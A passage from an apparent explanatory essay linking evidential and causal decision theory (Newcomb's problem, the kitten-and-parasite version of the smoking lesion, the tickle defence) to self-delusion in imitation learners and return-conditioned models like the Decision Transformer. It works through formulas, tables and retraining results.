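The privileged answer probably does not explain all the harm, since accuracy also fell when the teacher did not have it. The content of what the teacher sees may still matter, because different kinds of information produced different results. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a correct solution, an unrelated solution and neutral text of the same length, with the same reasoning mode and several training runs for each. A control in which teacher and student receive identical prompts would show how much the model changes without any difference in information.

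## The parallel with evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence when deciding what to do. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it indicates about the world, while in causal decision theory it depends on what the act causes. This distinction resembles the one between conditioning on an action and intervening on it, and for a single choice the two distinctions have the same formulas. But an agent can follow evidential decision theory without having auto-suggestive delusions, or have them while following causal decision theory.

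### Two ways to value an act

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define both theories on the causal graph used for the prize and the frog, with a hidden state θ, an act a and an outcome o. Let u(o) be how much the agent values each outcome. An evidential agent chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | a) × u(o), where P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

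A causal agent chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ_o P(o | do(a)) × u(o), where P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

Only the weights on θ differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces the split between evidential and causal decision theory to two views of what it means to assign a probability on the supposition that the agent chooses a certain act.

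Causal theorists argue that an act under my control should not change my beliefs about things it cannot affect. Evidential theorists reply that if I am more likely to act this way in some hidden states than in others, my act is evidence about the hidden state, whatever the causal relation between them.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the theories disagree was devised by the physicist William Newcomb and introduced to philosophers by Nozick (1969) in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a being that has never been known to predict wrongly predicts the choice. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

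Suppose the being is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both boxes at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent uses its present probability p that the opaque box is full. It values taking only the opaque box at p × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it takes both.

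According to *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), most philosophers in 1969 knew Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance, under which an agent should prefer an act that turns out better in every possible state of the world.

With these sums, the being only has to predict correctly more than 50.05 per cent of the time for an evidential agent to take one box. Everitt and colleagues therefore think problems of this kind are fairly common, and mention employers who try to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy.

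Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 per cent favoured both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured one.

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, gave the causal side a formula. They begin with what a person asks when weighing a decision: if I were to do this, what would happen? In the notation of *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, the value of an act A is

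EU(A) = Σ_O Cr(A > O) × V(O)

Here A > O means "if A were the case, O would be the case", Cr is the agent's degree of belief in that conditional, and V(O) is the value of the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who believes the opaque box is full also believes that it would get $1,001,000 if it took both boxes.

This works only if the conditional holds the past fixed. In ordinary speech we sometimes reason backwards. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. It seems true that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. Someone who reasons this way about Newcomb's problem concludes that if he were to take both boxes, the being would have left the opaque one empty. The article nevertheless accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how they mean the conditional.

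David Lewis published another version of causal decision theory in 1981. His agent lists hypotheses about how outcomes depend on its acts and weights each hypothesis by its current probability. Each value of the latent variable θ in the boxes example is such a hypothesis. For instance, θ = 1 means that opening box 1 would reveal the prize and opening box 2 would reveal the frog. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that Lewis thought causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", a view Rabinowicz found too conciliatory at the time.

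### The lesion and the tickle

In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents usually end up richer than causal agents. The smoking lesion is the standard case against evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then have cancer more often than other people, so an evidential agent who would enjoy a cigarette refuses it, even though refusing doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion.

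Because smoking is known to cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, 80 per cent of those who have it would pet the kitten, and 20 per cent of the others would. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

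| | Probability of parasite, evidential | Value, evidential | Probability of parasite, causal | Value, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 | −7 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Do not pet it | 0.2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone to avoid bad news. It gives up a pleasure even though its choice doesn't affect whether the news is true.

Defenders of evidential decision theory have an answer, which philosophers call the tickle defence. The parasite can influence the choice only by way of something in the agent, such as a felt attraction to the kitten (the "tickle"). The agent can notice this attraction before it decides. Suppose that 90 per cent of hosts feel it and 10 per cent of other people do. An agent who feels it should already give the parasite a probability of 0.9. If the choice depends on nothing else that is connected with the parasite, then

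P(parasite | attraction, pet) = P(parasite | attraction, not pet) = 0.9

Petting is now worth 1 − 9 = −8 and not petting is worth −9, so the evidential agent pets the kitten too.

In the graph, observing the attraction blocks the back-door path from the act to the parasite, as observing θ does for the imitator.

The defence depends on how well the agent knows its own motives. If the parasite worked through a habit the agent could not detect, the act would still be evidence of the parasite. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor relies on feelings the agent can notice, the choice gives the agent no further evidence about the prediction, so an evidential agent takes both boxes. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent's program may leave the agent with no such clue.

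### A sure 0.7 for the box

Suppose the imitator has picked one of the two boxes at random and has not yet opened it. The prize is worth 1 and the frog is worth nothing. Someone offers the imitator a guaranteed 0.7 in exchange for the box.

If the imitator conditions on its pick, it uses P(prize | a) = 1, values the box at 1 and refuses. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it uses P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, values the box at 0.5 and accepts. Refusing earns 0.5 a round on average and accepting earns 0.7, so the delusion costs 0.2 a round. It would cost more if the imitator had to buy the box first, because it would pay almost 1 for something worth 0.5.

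These two calculations weight θ by P(θ | a) and P(θ), as the evidential and causal formulas do. This similarity doesn't by itself establish that the deluded imitator follows evidential decision theory, or that causal decision theory would prevent the delusion.

### Whose behaviour the probabilities describe

An evidential theorist can reply that the imitator used the wrong probabilities. The formula uses the probability of the prize given that *this agent* picked the box, but the imitator used the probability given that the expert picked it. A model of the imitator's own play replaces the expert's P(a | θ) with π(a), the probability that the imitator picks box a. Since π(a) is the same for every θ, it cancels when we condition on the pick, leaving P(θ), which is also P(θ | do(a)) in the expert's model. Conditioning in a model of one's own behaviour therefore gives the same belief as intervening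 in a model of the expert's behaviour. An evidential agent that knows how it picked the box values it at 0.5 and accepts the offer.

Swamy and colleagues make the same point for long histories with two causal graphs. In the expert's graph, the hidden context has an arrow to every action, while in the learner's graph it can affect an action only through the states the learner has seen. Conditioning on the history in the learner's graph gives the same belief about the context as treating every past action as an intervention. A third graph shows what behaviour cloning assumes, which is that the expert has taken every action so far and then hands over control.

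We can also see this as a tickle defence that never fails. The imitator's action depends only on its visible history and a random number that is independent of θ. Once the imitator has taken the history into account, its action gives it no further evidence about θ.

A causal agent, however, can be deluded. In Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of causal decision theory, the agent intervenes only on its next act. Its belief about the hidden state is P(θ | history), where the history includes its earlier acts as ordinary evidence. If this agent has only a model of the expert, it assigns probability 1 to θ = 1 after picking box 1. Neither do(accept) nor do(refuse) changes that belief, so it refuses the 0.7. In the five-armed bandit, it would form the same false beliefs from its pulls as the conditional policy.

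The delusions arise when a model treats its past actions as evidence, whereas evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate actions the agent has yet to choose. The Bayesian control rule also intervenes on past actions, which causal decision theory does not require.

### When somebody predicts the pick

The equivalence fails if the imitator's own act is correlated with θ. Suppose someone reads the imitator's program and its random number in advance, and puts the prize in the box it will pick. The table compares four ways to value that box, before and after the imitator picks it. The evidential and causal agents both have accurate probabilities for their own behaviour, and both initially assign probability 1/2 to each arrangement.

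| Situation | Conditioning in the expert's model | Intervening on the pick | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Average contents of the picked box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody predicts, before the pick | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody predicts, after the pick | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody predicts, before the pick | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Somebody predicts, after the pick | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

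The two agents disagree only in the third row. If they could take a sure 0.7 instead of picking a box, the evidential agent would pick a box and the causal agent would take the 0.7. The causal agent would argue that the prize is already in its box and picking cannot move it. Intervening on the pick gives the causal answer here, so anyone who applies the do-operator to a future choice has sided with causal decision theory.

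In the fourth row, treating the pick as an intervention is a mistake under both theories. The pick has already been made and is evidence about where the prize is, but an imitator that treats it as an intervention sells a guaranteed prize for 0.7. Treating past actions as interventions is therefore justified by the fact that nothing connected the imitator's action with θ except the history the imitator could see.

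A network that has trained on its own play avoids both mistakes, because it learns to predict the contents of the boxes from how its own picks turned out. It would learn 0.5 if nobody predicted its picks and 1 if somebody did.

### Several choices in a row

When an agent faces a series of choices, evidential decision theory has two versions. The agent can treat only its next act as evidence, or its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues call these action-evidential and policy-evidential decision theory. They prove that causal decision theory has only one version, because intervening on later acts provides no information about the next observation.

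A longer version of the kitten problem shows the difference. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as a sign that it is healthy, so it doesn't pay the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it goes to the doctor. The causal agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten if it meets one.

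They also change Newcomb's problem in two ways. In one version, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before it chooses. They programmed all three kinds of agent, which made the following choices.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both |
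| With the contract, offered before the prediction | Does not sign, takes one box | Does not sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| With a chance to look | Does not look, takes one box | Does not look, takes one box | Does not care about looking, takes both |
| Kitten | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

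The evidential agents avoid looking because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside, and the being would have predicted that. The causal agent pays for the contract because signing it can still influence the prediction.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, causal agents do worse in the versions of Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do worse in the kitten problem, so they accept neither theory as final. The tickle defence would help evidential agents do better, but it requires an attraction that the agent can notice, and the formal examples don't include one.

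Everitt and colleagues also show how much a causal agent's choices depend on the causal graph. A modeller can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and treat it as chance without changing the probability of any action or observation. This does not affect the evidential agents, but it can reverse the causal agent's choices. They know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. An imitator faces the same difficulty with the two arrangements of boxes that produce identical records.

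### Agents that have to learn about themselves

The evidential theorist's reply to the sure offer assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its own behaviour. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine joint AIXI, an agent that cannot have one. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every environment a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI normally treats its actions as inputs from outside, whereas joint AIXI predicts its actions and observations together as a single sequence, as a language model does.

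In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well, including the action the agent is now considering. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI's beliefs as a kind of action-evidential decision theory. But computing AIXI's choices is harder than computing any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes the agent correctly.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent the agent from learning a very simple environment. Each action is 0 or 1, and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident of this rule, and the probability it gave to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. No computer program can generate such a sequence, and the proof treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

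The universal distribution allows for sequences that stop, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture of hypotheses that is closer to the Bayesian control rule. Each hypothesis may connect actions with observations in any way, but its weight depends only on how well it predicted the observations. They write that the mixture seems to give some weight to both decision theories but evaluates them by causal standards.

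In other designs, the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself. Reflective AIXI does this by giving the hypotheses access to a special oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think it neatly resolves the problems they found, but it still needs unlimited computation.

### Asking a model for a good outcome

The closest practical relative of evidential choice is a model that an engineer asks for a result. The engineer trains a sequence model on recordings that begin with a label for how they ended, such as a win or the total reward (the return). To make the model act, the engineer puts the label for a good result first and lets the model continue. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and co-workers introduced in 2021, works in this way. If g is the requested result, the model draws its action from

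P(a | g) = P(a) × P(g | a) / P(g)

An evidential agent that cared only about the result g would choose the action with the highest P(g | a). The model instead samples each action with probability proportional to P(g | a) times P(a), where P(a) is how often the recorded players chose that action. It therefore behaves like a typical player among those who got g.

Ortega and colleagues point out that this can cause a delusion before the model has acted. The result depends on θ, so in the recordings it is evidence about θ. But the engineer chose the label, so the label is not evidence about θ.

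A game with two options shows the effect. The safe option always gives a return of 0.9. The gamble depends on a hidden draw, made in advance, that is a win one time in ten. It returns 1 if the draw was a win and 0 otherwise. The recorded players cannot see the draw and choose each option half the time. Of 1,000 recordings, 500 show a return of 0.9, 450 show a return of 0, and 50, all winning gambles, show a return of 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore always gambles and assigns probability 1 to a winning draw. Its average return is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the safe option.

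An evidential agent would avoid this failure. Given the same recordings, it would compare an average of 0.1 after gambling with 0.9 after playing safe, and choose the safe option, as a causal agent would. The model goes wrong because it predicts which action lucky players took. That would be harmless without randomness or hidden state, because an action that once led to the requested return would lead to it again.

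### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues describe a second way models can fail when asked for a good result, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its next action as if a less competent agent would choose its later actions. This can happen even if nothing about the environment is hidden.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The recorded players choose every card at random, so they win with probability 1/4 after starting with a diamond and 1/2 after starting with a heart. The model asked for a win starts with a diamond with probability

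(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

Yet if the model did start with a diamond, it would win every time, because it has been asked for a win and the only way to win from there is to play two more diamonds. It avoids the best opening because most of the recorded players who started with a diamond didn't follow it with two more.

The confounder here is the policy behind the later actions. An opening diamond is evidence that the player will probably lose, just as petting a kitten is evidence of illness. All three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would start with a diamond, because they evaluate each act assuming they will follow their own plan afterwards. The error again arises because the model's probabilities describe somebody else's behaviour.

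To measure the incoherence, Douglas and colleagues compare a policy π with the policy that results from asking it for success. Let R = 1 mean success and s be the current state of the game. The new policy is

G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, R = 1)

where P_π gives the probabilities when π chooses the actions. The incoherence of π is the relative entropy between G(π) and π, added up over all states. It is zero if asking for success changes nothing.

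Their remedy is to retrain the model on its own games and then ask for success again. They prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy and that the incoherence goes to zero. The proof assumes a finite game with fully visible states, a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. For a game with a single move, the probability of an action after k rounds is proportional to

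π₀(a) × P(R = 1 | a)^k

Each round multiplies the advantage of a better action over a worse one by the same factor. In longer games, the last move improves first, which raises the measured value of the moves that prepare for it.

The card game shows this progress. At each step, the incoherence at the first card is the relative entropy between the next policy's probabilities for that card and the current ones.

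| Times asked for a win | Starts with a diamond | Wins | Incoherence at the first card, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.041 |

At first the model moves away from the best opening because the random players' record still makes that opening look bad. After that, the model learns from its own games, in which an opening diamond always wins.

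Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, asked it for wins against an opponent who moved at random, and twice retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. The measured gap between the model's moves with and without the request fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a fall only in the long run, and in the card game the gap at the first card also grows before it shrinks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but does not yet show that it removes incoherence.

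The reward of 0 or 1 matters for the theorem. If the safe option in the game of chance won with probability 0.9 and the gamble with probability 0.1, retraining would favour the safe option by 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. But if the safe option instead always gives a reward of 0.9, and the model is asked for a return of exactly 1, retraining cannot help, because the safe option never produces that return. The model would keep gambling, which is the best way to get exactly 1.

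Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining on delusions, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are always the same and five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so a model trained on them predicts that the lock will open even when it has guessed the last five digits. They measured delusion as the relative entropy between the model's predictions of success and the correct ones. After the model was retrained on its own attempts, with failures recorded as such, this score fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining had corrected the false prediction of success, but the model still had to guess the five random digits.

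Asking the model for success can undo this correction. Suppose the imitator with the two boxes retrains on its own play, and each recording starts with a label for what the box turned out to contain. Half of the recordings now show a frog, but all of those start with the label "frog". If the engineer puts the label "prize" first, the model picks a box at random and again predicts the prize with probability 1, so it does not take the sure 0.7. To get the correct value of 0.5, the engineer has to ask for the prediction without the label.
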